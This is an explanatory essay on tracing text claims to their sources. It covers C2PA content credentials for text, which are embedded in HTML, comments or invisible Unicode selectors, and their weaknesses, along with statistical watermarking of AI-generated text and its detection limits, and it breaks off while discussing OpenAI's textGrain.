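# What provenance infrastructure for text claims could and could not achieve

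## What it means to trace a text claim to its source

The provenance of a text is where it came from and what happened to it on the way to the reader. Provenance infrastructure consists of the technical standards, digital signatures, hidden marks in the wording and public records that let a person or a program check this. Engineers designed most of today's systems for photographs, audio and video, and they suit text less well.

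A text claim is a statement in words that can be true or false, such as "The plant closed in March", unlike an instruction such as "Read our full coverage". Readers mostly want provenance for claims, because they believe and repeat them. Nearly all of the infrastructure attaches to files, web pages or emails instead, and this mismatch causes much of the difficulty with text.

### One sentence and its copies

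In an invented case, a local newspaper prints the sentence "The plant closed in March with the loss of 400 jobs". The reporter got the figure from a union official over the phone, but the article does not mention the official. Within a week, four copies are circulating.

| Version | Wording | Same words? | Same claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation on a rival site | "The plant closed in March with the loss of 400 jobs" | Yes | Yes |
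| Paraphrase on a blog | Four hundred people lost their jobs when the factory shut in March | No | Nearly |
| German translation | Das Werk schloss im März, 400 Arbeitsplätze gingen verloren | No | Yes |
| AI summary | The company laid off 400 workers when it closed the plant this spring | No | No |

The blog's wording slightly changes the meaning, because a plant can lose 400 jobs while only 360 people leave, if 40 of those jobs were already vacant. The AI summary changes it more by saying "laid off", which excludes people who retired or moved to another site. Nothing in the newspaper's sentence supports that exclusion.

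Zhang, Ives and Roth (2020), in *Who said it, and Why?*, formalised this kind of history as a claim provenance graph. Each node pairs a source with a statement it made. An arrow links an earlier statement to a later one it influenced, and the arrows never form a loop. Each arrow is labelled identical, paraphrased, textually entailed (the earlier statement supports the later one) or motivated (the earlier one merely prompted it). In the plant example, the rival site's arrow is "identical", the blog's is roughly "paraphrased", and the AI summary's is at best "motivated". The paper's example is a rumour that Facebook would start charging its users. It was traced to the fake news site National Report, which carried the statement that Facebook could cease to exist unless it dealt with its rising costs. In September 2014 the site published a made-up article announcing a fee of $2.99 a month, and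 other websites then repeated the claim.

Language models now do a lot of this copying, and they change claims in the process. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase single sentences reporting scientific findings. Between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases differed from the original in how certain they sounded, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. Repeated paraphrasing increased the effect on radiology reports, where a small Claude model raised the certainty in 20% of cases after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. I treat these rates as rough.

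 The people who checked the scoring agreed only weakly about which of two texts sounded surer, and most of the models were small ones.

Attribution can also be lost when a claim is retold. For *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026) had models rewrite about 2,000 news articles as summaries and as stories. Among other things, they looked for "claim laundering", where a claim introduced by "Police said" is restated as plain fact. It was common in both forms, but the AI judges disagreed about it too often to support a finer comparison. In the plant example, the newspaper itself laundered the claim by dropping the union official.

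Translation can leave a claim intact or ruin it. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) used small models that are now old to translate news items from English into another language and back a hundred times. The facts held up fairly well when the other language was French. When it was Thai, a story about a lorry driver fined for losing a load of slabs had become, by the tenth round, a story about a bus that received a $50,000 fine. By the hundredth round, it was about a small car receiving compensation.

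### Four questions

A reader who sees one of these copies might want to know who published it, whether a machine wrote it, where the claim first came from, or whether the claim is true. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

Tracing a claim to its source does not establish that the claim is true. Suppose the newspaper reported that the plant lost 400 jobs, but the company's payroll shows 340. The claim is false even though the newspaper did publish the sentence, a human reporter wrote it, and the figure came from the union official. If the payroll showed 400, the claim would be true even if a language model had drafted the article from the reporter's notes. The rival site can prove that it published the quotation, but a reader learns nothing from that about the phone call behind it.

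In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer distributed a summer supplement with a list of recommended books. Fortune (2025) reported that the supplement's writer had used AI for research without checking the output, and that more than half of the books did not exist. According to 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, the Sun-Times had licensed the supplement from King Features, a company owned by the magazine publisher Hearst, and nobody at the newspaper's parent organisation reviewed it. A valid digital signature from the Sun-Times on that page would have correctly identified the publisher, but it would not have shown whether the books existed.

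The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which maintains the main technical standard for media provenance, says in its explainer that provenance information alone cannot establish whether content is true. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, that a valid record helps only as far as the reader trusts whoever signed it.

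Provenance is still evidence, and sometimes good evidence, about whether a claim is true. If ten articles give the figure of 400 and all lead back to one phone call, the reader has one source, not ten. Knowing a claim's origin also shows where an error is likely to have entered. *Same Change, Different Meaning*, a 2026 paper on AI editing, cites a 2014 study of health news by Sumner and colleagues. In that study, 81% of news stories overstated a causal claim when the university's press release had done so, compared with 18% when the release had not.

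### Hashes, signatures, certificates and timestamps

The words "according to the newspaper" don't establish that a text came from the newspaper, because anyone can type them. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) separates claimed provenance, which is whatever a text asserts about its own origin, from authenticated provenance, which something outside the text establishes. Its argument compares Q₁, the probability distribution of texts that the real newspaper would produce, with Q₀, the distribution of texts from a forger. If the two origins are equally likely beforehand, the lowest error rate that any test on the text can reach is (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between Q₁ and Q₀, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. A forger who can copy everything the test looks at drives TV to 0, and the test does no better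 than a coin toss. A tag that depends on a key the forger lacks pushes TV towards 1.

Cryptography supplies such tags, starting with the hash. A hash function takes any string of bytes and returns a short, fixed-length value that serves as a fingerprint of those bytes. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies several such functions, including SHA-256, which returns 256 bits however long the message is. It is infeasible to find two different messages with the same hash, and any change to a message will almost certainly change its hash. So a reader who has the newspaper's hash for an article can tell whether a copy of the file is exact. The hash does not identify anyone, since anybody can compute it.

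A digital signature adds the identity of a key. The newspaper's software generates two linked numbers, a private key that the newspaper keeps secret and a public key that it gives to everyone. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) describes the usual procedure:

1. The newspaper's software hashes the article.
2. It combines the hash with the private key to compute the signature, and sends this along with the article.
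3. The reader's software hashes the article it received.
4. It tests that hash and the signature against the public key.

The test succeeds only if the article is unchanged and the signature came from the matching private key. Anyone who steals the private key can therefore sign as the newspaper, and the test will succeed.

The reader also needs to know whose key it is. NIST points out that anyone with a working pair of keys could sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. A certificate addresses this by pairing a public key with its owner's name in a small file signed by a certification authority, an organisation that the reader's software already trusts. The reader then relies on the authority to have checked who asked for the certificate.

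A timestamp proves that data existed before a given time. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) sets out a protocol in which the newspaper sends a timestamping service the hash of its article, and the service adds the time, signs the result and returns it. The timestamp does not show who wrote the article, because the service never sees the text and leaves out the requester's name. A plagiarist could get a timestamp for the same article an hour later. Timestamps are useful mainly for keeping old signatures checkable. If the newspaper loses its key and the authority revokes the certificate, a timestamp can show that the signature dates from before the revocation.

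With all four in place, a reader can establish that the holder of the newspaper's key signed exactly these bytes before a certain date. This is strong evidence of who published the words, but it is not evidence about the phone call, the possible use of a language model or the real number of jobs.

### Exact words and the claim they express

Changing "400" to "four hundred" in the newspaper's sentence leaves the claim the same but produces a completely different hash, so a signature on the original sentence fails on the new one. Replacing a straight quotation mark with a curly one, or adding a space at the end, has the same effect on the hash.

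Changing one word can also change the claim. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) gives the example of an AI editor that changes "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". If the true value is 1.49 percent, the original wording is correct but the edited version is false.

Identical words can also express different claims. "The plant closed in March with the loss of 400 jobs" could describe a car factory in 2019 or a paper mill in 2026, and the two sentences would have the same hash. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a system for summarising several documents at once. When the system takes a claim out of its paragraph, a language model restores the missing subject, time and place. The paper warns that the model can fill in the wrong ones, so the system stores a verbatim quotation next to each restored claim and drops any claim whose quotation it cannot find in the source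 document.

Tidying the text before hashing it (lower-casing everything, collapsing the spaces, turning number words into digits) fixes the mismatch caused by "four hundred", but not those caused by the blog's paraphrase or the German translation. Rules loose enough to match those would probably also match "roughly" with "exactly". A hash function can't determine whether two sentences make the same claim, because that requires judging what they mean.

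This is why there is interest in claim-level provenance, a checkable record attached to one claim instead of to a whole document or site. A claim is unanchored if no checkable record ties it to an identified source. Even if the newspaper signs everything it prints, the blog's paraphrase is unanchored unless the blogger adds a record that leads back to the article.

### Why text is harder than images

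Some cameras and phones can sign photographs as they take them. Young and colleagues list such devices from Google, Nikon, Leica and Canon, and argue that the signatures deserve trust only when secure hardware inside the device protects the key. With that protection, a signed photograph of locked factory gates is some evidence that a particular camera recorded that scene. Text has no equivalent, because a keyboard's signature would show only that somebody typed the sentence about the plant, which nobody disputes.

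Text is also easy to copy without its history. Someone who retypes a sentence reproduces it exactly, without the loss of quality that comes from photographing a picture on a screen, but the copy has no signature, file data or edit history. Losing a provenance mark while the meaning survives is called stripping, and it often happens to text by accident.

A short text also has little room for a hidden mark. An image has millions of pixels, and a program can adjust many of them slightly without anyone noticing. The plant sentence has eleven words, or about fifteen tokens, the units in which a language model writes. Few of those can change without changing the claim or spoiling the English. Young and colleagues note that all methods of hiding a mark in text are vulnerable to paraphrase and do worse on short passages, which is one reason their study concentrates on images, audio and video.

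Images also allow approximate matching. A "soft" hash of a photograph stays the same after minor edits, so a database can recognise the picture again. The plant sentence has hundreds of reasonable wordings in English alone, and the difference between a harmless rewording and a new claim may be a single word. One advantage of text is that anyone can paste the newspaper's sentence into a search engine and find exact copies in seconds.

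### The systems that apply to text

Six kinds of system and one law cover most attempts to trace text claims to their sources, and they address different questions.

- Content credentials are signed records of origin and edits in the C2PA format. They are the leading standard for images, so text is a natural test of how far the same design stretches.
- Watermarks are statistical patterns in a model's word choices. They address whether a machine wrote the words, and they sit in the wording itself, so copying and pasting does not remove them.
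- The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output, text included, in a machine-readable way. It turns a research problem into a legal duty.
- Signed email matters because mail servers already sign ordinary messages in bulk, which provides actual experience of what a signature on text can prove.
- Signed web pages and posts would let a reader check the newspaper's article later and away from its site. This is the most direct answer to who published the words.
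- ClaimReview, a format for fact-checkers' verdicts, and nanopublications, small records of single scientific statements, are attempts at claim-level provenance.
- Tracing tools look for a claim's source after publication and need no cooperation from the publisher. *TROVE* (2025), for instance, defines the task as finding the source sentences behind each sentence of a text and labelling the relation, such as quotation, compression, inference or negation.

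## Content credentials embedded in text (C2PA)

Content credentials first covered plain text in January 2026, with version 2.3 of the specification, which C2PA (2026) announced the following month. Version 2.4, from April 2026, has three methods for attaching a credential to text, all of which use the same signed record, called a manifest.

### Building and checking a manifest

Suppose the local newspaper's publishing software supports the standard. When the editor publishes the plant article, the software builds a manifest from the parts that C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, defines:

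1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the article's history. One might record when the reporter created the text, and another that an AI tool suggested the headline.
2. It hashes the article and stores the hash as a further assertion. C2PA calls this a hard binding, because the hash fits only this exact text.
3. It lists the assertions in a single data structure, which C2PA calls a "claim". The word has nothing to do with claims such as "The plant closed in March", so "signed list" is a clearer name.
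4. It signs the list with the newspaper's private key and includes the certificate. It can also add a timestamp.
5. It packs everything together and either puts the result into the article or stores it at a separate address.

A reader checks the article with a program called a validator. It verifies the signature, confirms that the assertions match the signed list, and hashes the article again to compare with the stored hash. It also checks whether the authority behind the certificate is on the C2PA trust list, C2PA's register of certification authorities.

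C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes three validation results. "Trusted" means everything matches and the signer is on the trust list. "Valid" means everything matches but the signer may not be on the list. The third result is that the validator finds no credentials, either because nobody attached any or because they were lost in transit. A forger can get a "Valid" result by making their own certificate in a newspaper's name and signing a false article with it.

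A manifest can still be "trusted" if the newspaper falsely asserts that no AI tool touched the text, because under C2PA's guiding principles a validator checks only that the assertions belong to the article, have the right form and show no tampering. The named signer could also be the maker of the publishing software instead of the newspaper, since C2PA describes the trust list as covering authorities that certify "hardware & software signers".

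Manifests can form a chain. When someone edits a signed article with a tool that supports the standard, the tool adds a new manifest that refers to the old one. A manifest can also record translation, so a cooperative translator could sign "Das Werk schloss im März" with a record that links it to the English article, even though the two texts have completely different hashes. This works only if everyone who changes the text uses software that supports the standard, and a bad translation would get the same record as a good one.

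A manifest normally describes a whole file, but an assertion can point to one passage. Version 2.3 of the specification (C2PA, 2026) gives the examples of a paragraph of a Word document that an AI assistant edited and characters 10 to 20 of a paragraph in a PDF. Publishers may define their own kinds of assertion, so the newspaper could use one to record that the figure in the plant sentence came from a union official. That would come close to claim-level provenance. But the pointer relies on the internal structure of a format such as PDF or Word, and it isn't carried over when someone copies the sentence out of the file.

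### Web pages and structured files

In a web page, the manifest goes into the head, a part of the HTML file that browsers read but do not display. The newspaper can put the whole manifest there, encoded as ordinary letters and digits in Base64, or link to a manifest stored elsewhere. C2PA prefers the link, according to the documentation of WritersLogic's *c2pa-html 0.1.0*, a free library that implements the method. If the manifest is in the page, the hash covers everything except the manifest. If the page only links to it, the hash covers the whole page, including the link, so changing the link breaks the match.

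The library hashes the bytes of the page exactly as stored. If a content management system changes the style of quotation marks in the code, or a delivery network removes spare spaces, the hash no longer matches, although the reader sees the same article. WritersLogic says this is intended and advises signing the page only after all other software has finished processing it. Many news sites would find that difficult, because they build pages separately for different readers, with different adverts in the middle of the text.

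An altered article can also pass the check. A page can load a script from a separate file, and the script can change "400" to "340" on the reader's screen. The hash covers the line that loads the script but not the script itself, so it still matches.

The method for structured text suits source code, configuration files, subtitles and Markdown documents. These formats have comments or header blocks that programs skip. The method puts the manifest or its web address there, between a "BEGIN C2PA MANIFEST" marker and a matching "END" marker. WritersLogic's *c2pa-structured-text 0.1.1* supports the comment styles of languages from Python to SQL.

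An advantage of this design is that anyone who opens the file can see the block. But the text must again match the hash exactly. WritersLogic's *c2pa-vtt 0.2.0*, a library for subtitle files, comes with a warning that converting line endings or trimming spaces at the ends of lines will break the match, and moving a file between Windows and other systems often converts its line endings. The newspaper could sign its reporters' Markdown drafts this way, but its readers would never receive those files.

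### Invisible characters in plain text

A chat message or plain text file has no head or comments, so C2PA hides the manifest in the text itself using variation selectors. These are invisible characters in Unicode, the standard that assigns each character a number. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Chapter 23*, their proper use is to select a standardised variant of the preceding character. A selector after a heart symbol can make software show the red emoji instead of a black outline.

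C2PA writes the manifest as a string of Unicode variation selectors. Unicode has 256 of them, so each possible value of a byte gets its own selector. Encypher, a company that says it wrote C2PA's text specification, maintains the reference library. The library puts the string at the end of the text, after an invisible marker character and a short header that identifies it as a manifest.

The specification allows this method only where no other is feasible, according to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, WritersLogic's library for it. The method is in Appendix A.7 of version 2.3 of the specification and in A.8 of version 2.4, where A.7 covers web pages.

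The hidden string is large. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, 16 of the selectors take three bytes each and the other 240 take four. If all byte values are equally common in the manifest, the average cost per byte is

(16 × 3 + 240 × 4) / 256 ≈ 3.94 bytes.

A manifest of 5,000 bytes therefore becomes 5,000 invisible characters that take about 19,700 bytes. The plant sentence takes 51 bytes, so signing it alone would make it nearly 400 times as large. Even a 600-word article, at roughly 3,600 bytes, would be much smaller than the embedded manifest. The same manifest takes about 6,700 bytes as Base64 in a web page, and a marked block containing only a link takes around 100.

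Size matters most for the short texts that people share. A social network that limits posts to a few hundred characters would probably reject the signed sentence or cut off its end, where the manifest is.

### What happens to the plant article

The table shows what happens to two signed versions of the article: a web page with the manifest in its HTML head and a plain text file with a hidden manifest. "Fails" means the validator finds a manifest but the text no longer matches it.

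| Event | Signed web page | Signed plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Someone forwards the original file | Passes | Passes |
| A reader copies all the visible text | No manifest | Passes if the hidden characters come along and nothing changes |
| A blogger pastes the article below an introduction | No manifest | Fails |
| The rival site quotes the plant sentence | No manifest | No manifest, or fails if it was the last sentence |
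| Software turns straight quotation marks into curly ones | Fails | Fails |
| A filter deletes invisible characters | Passes, unless the page contained some | No manifest |

The hidden characters were designed for copying the whole article, and they are the only one of the three methods that helps in that case. They work poorly for quotations. A quotation from the middle of the article doesn't include the manifest, which is at the end. If the plant sentence comes last, the rival site may copy the manifest along with it. The validator then compares the hash of the entire article with a single sentence and reports a mismatch, so an accurate quotation looks like a forgery.

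Signing each sentence separately would not fix this. It would add 20 kilobytes per sentence, and Encypher's library treats a text with more than one hidden manifest as an error. For the same reason, if a news digest pastes two signed articles into one message, the combined text fails validation even if both were copied perfectly.

The standard allows for one kind of normalisation. Unicode has two ways to write the "ä" in "März", either as one character or as an "a" followed by a separate character for the dots, and software often converts one into the other. Before hashing plain text, a C2PA tool removes the hidden manifest and converts the remaining characters to a common form called NFC, so both versions of "März" produce the same hash. Changing curly quotation marks to straight ones or adding a space still changes the hash, and the methods for web pages and structured text do not convert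 to NFC.

Cleaning is harder to guard against, because website operators have good reasons to delete stray invisible characters. *Smuggling arbitrary data through an emoji* (Butler, 2025) shows how to hide any data in variation selectors. It calls the trick an abuse of Unicode and warns that people could use it to get material past human moderators. A filter that blocks such messages by deleting the selectors will also delete C2PA manifests, and the reader will then get the same result as for an article that was never signed.

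C2PA deals with lost manifests by keeping copies in a searchable repository and using the content to find them. Its implementation guidance recommends repositories for formats that cannot hold a manifest, and C2PA still lists text as an example, although newer methods can embed manifests in text. The search needs a soft binding, which is either a watermark or a soft hash like those that recognise edited photographs.

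WritersLogic's *c2pa text binding* includes a fingerprint of this kind for text. It condenses sentence lengths, paragraph shape, punctuation and small grammatical words into 256 bits, and two texts match if at most 24 bits differ. The fingerprint is meant to survive the replacement of words with synonyms. It will also survive a change from "400" to "340", which affects none of those features. A falsified copy would lead the reader to the newspaper's manifest just as an accurate one would, and only the exact hash would show that something had changed. The fingerprint can hardly identify a single sentence, because thousands of other sentences share its length and its few small words.

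### The objection from Unicode

C2PA did not consult Unicode's maintainers before it repurposed their characters. On 13 January 2026, *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) brought the scheme to the attention of the Unicode Technical Committee, which decides what goes into the standard. Constable and Hadley argued that C2PA uses valid characters in a way that does not conform to the standard, because the rules for variation selectors are binding and a string of 5,000 selectors that select no variants violates them. They admitted that the chapter containing those rules does not explicitly mention conformance, which left some room for misunderstanding.

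The committee had recently considered a similar proposal for two new control characters to declare that AI wrote a text. It broadly agreed with its advisers that such information belongs in markup. The advisers pointed out that invisible control characters can disrupt searching and the display of scripts, and that Unicode had already abandoned several similar attempts, including invisible language tags. Constable and Hadley conceded that this argument has little force against C2PA's design, because a block of selectors at the end of a text is unlikely to harm searching or display.

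They suspected that the EU AI Act's duty to mark AI-generated text had made the matter urgent. People who work on Unicode might assume that the duty covers only formats with a place for metadata, such as HTML and PDF, but regulators might also expect a mark in a bare text file. They reported that Microsoft would argue for leaving plain text out.

The Unicode Consortium (2026) scheduled the paper for discussion on 21 January. According to the minutes, the committee discussed fragility, security and conformance, and members noted that text with embedded metadata is really structured data. The committee recommended a formal liaison with C2PA, and the Consortium assigned someone to clarify which uses of variation selectors do not conform. A later proposal would add formal definitions to Unicode 18.0, including one for "misplaced" invisible characters. Outside specifications that use the selectors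 to add invisible metadata prompted the proposal, which leaves open whether software should treat misplaced characters differently in future.

That last objection could decide whether the method survives. C2PA kept the method in version 2.4, three months after the committee's discussion, but the manifest stays hidden only because software ignores selectors it cannot apply. If programs began to display the selectors, thousands of odd symbols would appear after a signed sentence. Deleting them would remove the manifest. The objection does not affect the methods for web pages and structured files, which put the manifest in a place meant for metadata.

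### Weaknesses in the standard itself

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, April 2026), a security study, questions how much a manifest proves even when it stays with the text. The team analysed versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the C2PA specification, partly with formal methods, which check a protocol's logic mathematically. It included researchers from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and the US National Security Agency.

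They found that the specification has only two security goals. Validators should detect tampering with the credentials, and they should detect changes to the file outside an "exclusion range", a part of the file that the hash skips. The team argued that any provenance system also needs three goals that C2PA leaves out:

- The signing tool and the validator should agree on the timestamp.
- Validators with the same trust lists and the same version of the specification should reach the same verdict.
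- Validators should detect a change to any part of the file.

The team judged that C2PA meets none of the five criteria, mainly because validators do not have to check whether a certificate's owner has revoked it. A photographer, Adam Horshack, got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid, while another conforming tool reported it as invalid. Neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. C2PA made the check optional to protect privacy, because asking an authority about a certificate can reveal what someone is reading. The team accepts this concern but recommends that validators instead download a list of revoked certificates, which C2PA forbids.

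Somebody can also replace a timestamp without detection. The timestamp protects the signature, which protects the article, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. Signatures do not always stay checkable after a certificate expires. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

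The study's examples are photographs, but most of the flaws are in the manifest and would affect a signed article equally. A thief with the newspaper's private key could keep signing false stories after the newspaper had revoked the certificate, and some validators would accept them. A swapped timestamp could make the newspaper appear to have signed the plant article in June instead of March, which matters if the dispute is about who reported the closure first. The exclusion range is probably less of a problem for text. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves a photograph's location out of the hash, so the researchers could change it without being detected. The text libraries leave out only the manifest or the block that holds it, so the hash covers every word of the article.

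C2PA and its critics also disagree about certification. C2PA runs a conformance programme, and its deployment guidance describes a pass as an independent signal that a product implements the standard correctly and meets a minimum level of security. Golaszewski and colleagues object that the programme sets no security requirements for validators and relies mostly on companies' own reports, and that nobody examines the source code. The two tools that gave contradictory verdicts on the Nikon image had both passed, which supports the critics. C2PA (2025) notes in a white paper that it sets requirements for files, signing tools and verifiers but does not define how developers implement them, which makes some variation between tools likely.

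According to the study, version 2.3 adopted some of the team's suggestions, but version 2.4 addressed none of the remaining concerns. The team considers C2PA promising but advises against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. For the plant article, that advice seems right if somebody has a motive to forge, but otherwise a "Trusted" result is still decent evidence of who signed.

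### Who signs text so far

Software for signing text exists, but most of it comes from two small sources. Encypher offers a free library in four programming languages and sells a service that manages keys and signs content for publishers. WritersLogic publishes free libraries, one for each embedding method, with version numbers such as 0.1.0 that mark them as early releases. These libraries attach a manifest and check the hash, but other tools must handle the signature and certificate. C2PA's official toolkit can handle both, but according to WritersLogic it has no stable support for subtitle files.

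Encypher also has a free verifier. It includes C2PA's own trust list and the list of Verified News Publishers kept by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. The IPTC list matters for text because it can connect a signature to a newsroom, while C2PA's list may connect it only to a product. By default the verifier makes no network requests and uses copies of the lists from 11 August 2026, supplied by Encypher. This protects the reader's privacy, but it also prevents the verifier from checking whether a newspaper has recently revoked its certificate.

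Adoption by publishers is much harder to find. C2PA said in February 2026 that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of content credentials, and by May, 54 products from 31 companies had passed its conformance programme. Neither figure is broken down by content type. The format overview in C2PA's July deployment guidance covers images, video, audio, PDFs and Office files, but does not mention plain text or web pages. The guidance lists the US Defense Department's media service, LinkedIn and YouTube as places that display credentials, but does not list any newspaper that signs the text of its articles.

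The same guidance advises caution with any content whose credentials are missing or invalid. This advice may become sensible for photographs as more cameras sign them, but for text it would currently mean being cautious about almost everything, including the newspaper's original article.

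## Statistical watermarks in AI-generated text

A statistical watermark is in the wording itself, so unlike most content credentials, it survives copying and pasting. A detector with a secret key can show that one company's model probably chose many of the words in a passage.

Between 2024 and 2026, watermarking moved from research papers into ordinary chatbots. *TextSeal2*, a paper from Meta (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), lists Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's models among the systems that now use it.

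### How a model picks a token

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours likelier tokens. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) uses the example "The weather today was cold and". The next word could plausibly be "grey" or "overcast", but is very unlikely to be "sugary". Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 60% and "overcast" 40%. Ordinary software generates a random number between 0 and 1, then writes "grey" if the number is below 0.6 and "overcast" otherwise.

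Watermarking software makes this choice with numbers that only look random:

1. It takes the last few tokens of the text, such as "was cold and", and combines them with a secret key.
2. A pseudorandom function, a close relative of a hash function, turns the combination into numbers. Nobody without the key can see a pattern in them.
3. The software uses the numbers to choose the next token.
4. Later, a detector with the same key recomputes the numbers from the finished text and tests whether the tokens fit them better than chance would allow.

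The detector needs neither the prompt nor the model. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published in December 2026, compares the method to coin flips that a program generates from a secret number. Anyone who knows the number can reproduce the flips, which look fair to everyone else. An ordinary coin would match twelve of them in a row only about once in 4,100 attempts. A token of text gives less evidence than a coin flip, because a model often has only one sensible next word, so the detector has to combine evidence from many tokens.

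Other companies, such as Pangram, sell detectors that need no key. These look for habits of style, such as Anthropic's example of how often AI models use the word "quietly". People can have the same habits, so the software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that checking whether a text reads like a model's work would flag too much human writing, whereas a person is very unlikely to match a secret key by accident.

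### From the first proposals to SynthID-Text

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed the basic idea in 2022. In the form that Sander and colleagues set out, the key gives each candidate token a number R between 0 and 1, and the software writes the token with the largest value of

R^(1/p),

where p is the token's probability. If the key gives "grey" 0.5 and "overcast" 0.7, the values are 0.5^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.31 and 0.7^(1/0.4) ≈ 0.41, so the software writes "overcast". Different preceding words would produce different numbers, and averaged over all possible keys "grey" still wins exactly 60% of the time. Researchers call a scheme distortion-free if it preserves the model's probabilities in this way.

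The detector recomputes R for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − R). Unmarked text averages 1 per token, and marked text scores higher because winning tokens tend to have a high R ("overcast" scores about 1.2 here). The drawback is that a user who asks the same question twice gets the same answer, because the key and the preceding words fully determine the next token.

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a different design in 2023. At each step, the software uses the key to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then raises the probabilities of the green tokens. The detector counts the green tokens in a text. If half the vocabulary is green, 200 unmarked tokens will include about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7, so a count of 130 is strong evidence of a watermark. Answers still vary because the software draws tokens at random. But favoring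 green tokens distorts the model's probabilities, so the software can choose a slightly worse word because it is green.

SynthID-Text avoids much of both problems. It draws several candidates for the next token at random from the model's own probabilities and uses the key only to choose among them. Google announced it in Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024), and Dathathri, See and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in October 2024 as *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text.

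OpenAI took longer to adopt watermarks, although Aaronson had worked there. In a survey of ChatGPT users quoted by Willison (2024), nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks and a rival did not. Willison, a programmer and blogger, concluded that watermarks would put a company at a disadvantage without stopping determined cheats, who could use another model. The EU's marking requirement has since weakened his argument about commercial disadvantage, because it applies to every provider that serves the European market.

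### One layer of the tournament

SynthID-Text picks each token by a knockout tournament. As *MirrorMark* (2026) describes it, a tournament with L layers starts with 2^L candidates drawn from the model's probabilities. The software pairs them off, and the key's values determine which candidate in each pair advances.

The simplest tournament has one layer and two candidates, and a key assigns each token a 0 or a 1. The candidate with the higher number wins, and the software settles ties at random. If "grey" has a 1 and "overcast" has a 0, "overcast" can win only if the software draws it for both candidates.

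Let C be the chance that both draws are the same token. When they are the same, the key has nothing to decide, and the winner's expected bit is 0.5, as in unmarked text. When they differ, the winner's bit is 0 only if both candidates have a 0. That happens one time in four, so the expected bit is 0.75. Putting the two cases together gives

0.5C + 0.75(1 − C) = 0.5 + 0.25(1 − C).

Over T tokens, a marked text should therefore contain about 0.25(1 − C)T more ones than an unmarked text. Chance alone makes the count in an unmarked text vary with a standard deviation of 0.5√T. The detection score is the expected excess divided by that standard deviation:

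0.25(1 − C)T / 0.5√T = 0.5(1 − C)√T.

A detector with a false positive rate of 1% reports a mark when the score is above about 2.33. The table applies the formula to four texts, and the last column gives the approximate chance that the detector finds the mark.

| Text | T | C | Expected score | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose prose | 200 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 89% |
| Short loose prose | 50 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 30% |
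| One factual sentence | 20 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| Very long factual text | 5,000 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 89% |

The detector flags the watermarked factual sentence about 2% of the time and an unmarked one 1% of the time, so a positive result is almost no evidence of a watermark. The detection score grows with the square root of the text's length, so a factual text with a fifth as much freedom in word choice needs 25 times as many tokens to reach the same score.

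Anthropic makes the same point with a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia Mathematica*. Once the model has written "Principia", only "Mathematica" is right. C is then close to 1, and both candidates are the same word, so the watermark can't affect the choice. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on an Oxford research group's blog, gives the example of a token with a probability of 94%. That token fills nearly every place in the tournament and wins, whatever value the key gives it.

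This seriously limits how well watermarks can trace text claims. In the sentence about the plant, a model that reports accurately has to write "March" and "400", so those words carry almost no signal. The model has more freedom to choose between "lost their jobs" and "were laid off", so that choice can carry some signal, although it is also where the AI summary went wrong. The sentence is also far too short to test by itself.

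Deployed systems use many layers, and each layer gives the detector another bit to check for every token. Each added layer helps less, because the earlier ones leave less freedom in the choice of token. If "grey" and "overcast" start at 50% each and only "grey" has a 1, the first layer raises "grey" to 75% and C from 0.5 to 0.625. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) shows that the signal per layer must fall in every distortion-free scheme that stacks layers this way. Its remedy is to weaken each layer, which improved detection when there were many layers.

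Adding more layers does not help with "Mathematica". In *TTMark*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) try to loosen this limit by marking pairs of neighbouring tokens together instead of one token at a time. They report better detection in text where the model has little choice of words, without a loss of quality. But the model still has no choice over a pair such as "Principia Mathematica" if it has to name the book.

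### What OpenAI's textGrain changes

OpenAI announced its own watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Under Aaronson's rule, the key leaves no variety. To address this, textGrain limits how much of the randomness (entropy) in each choice the key may use up, and leaves the rest to fresh random numbers.

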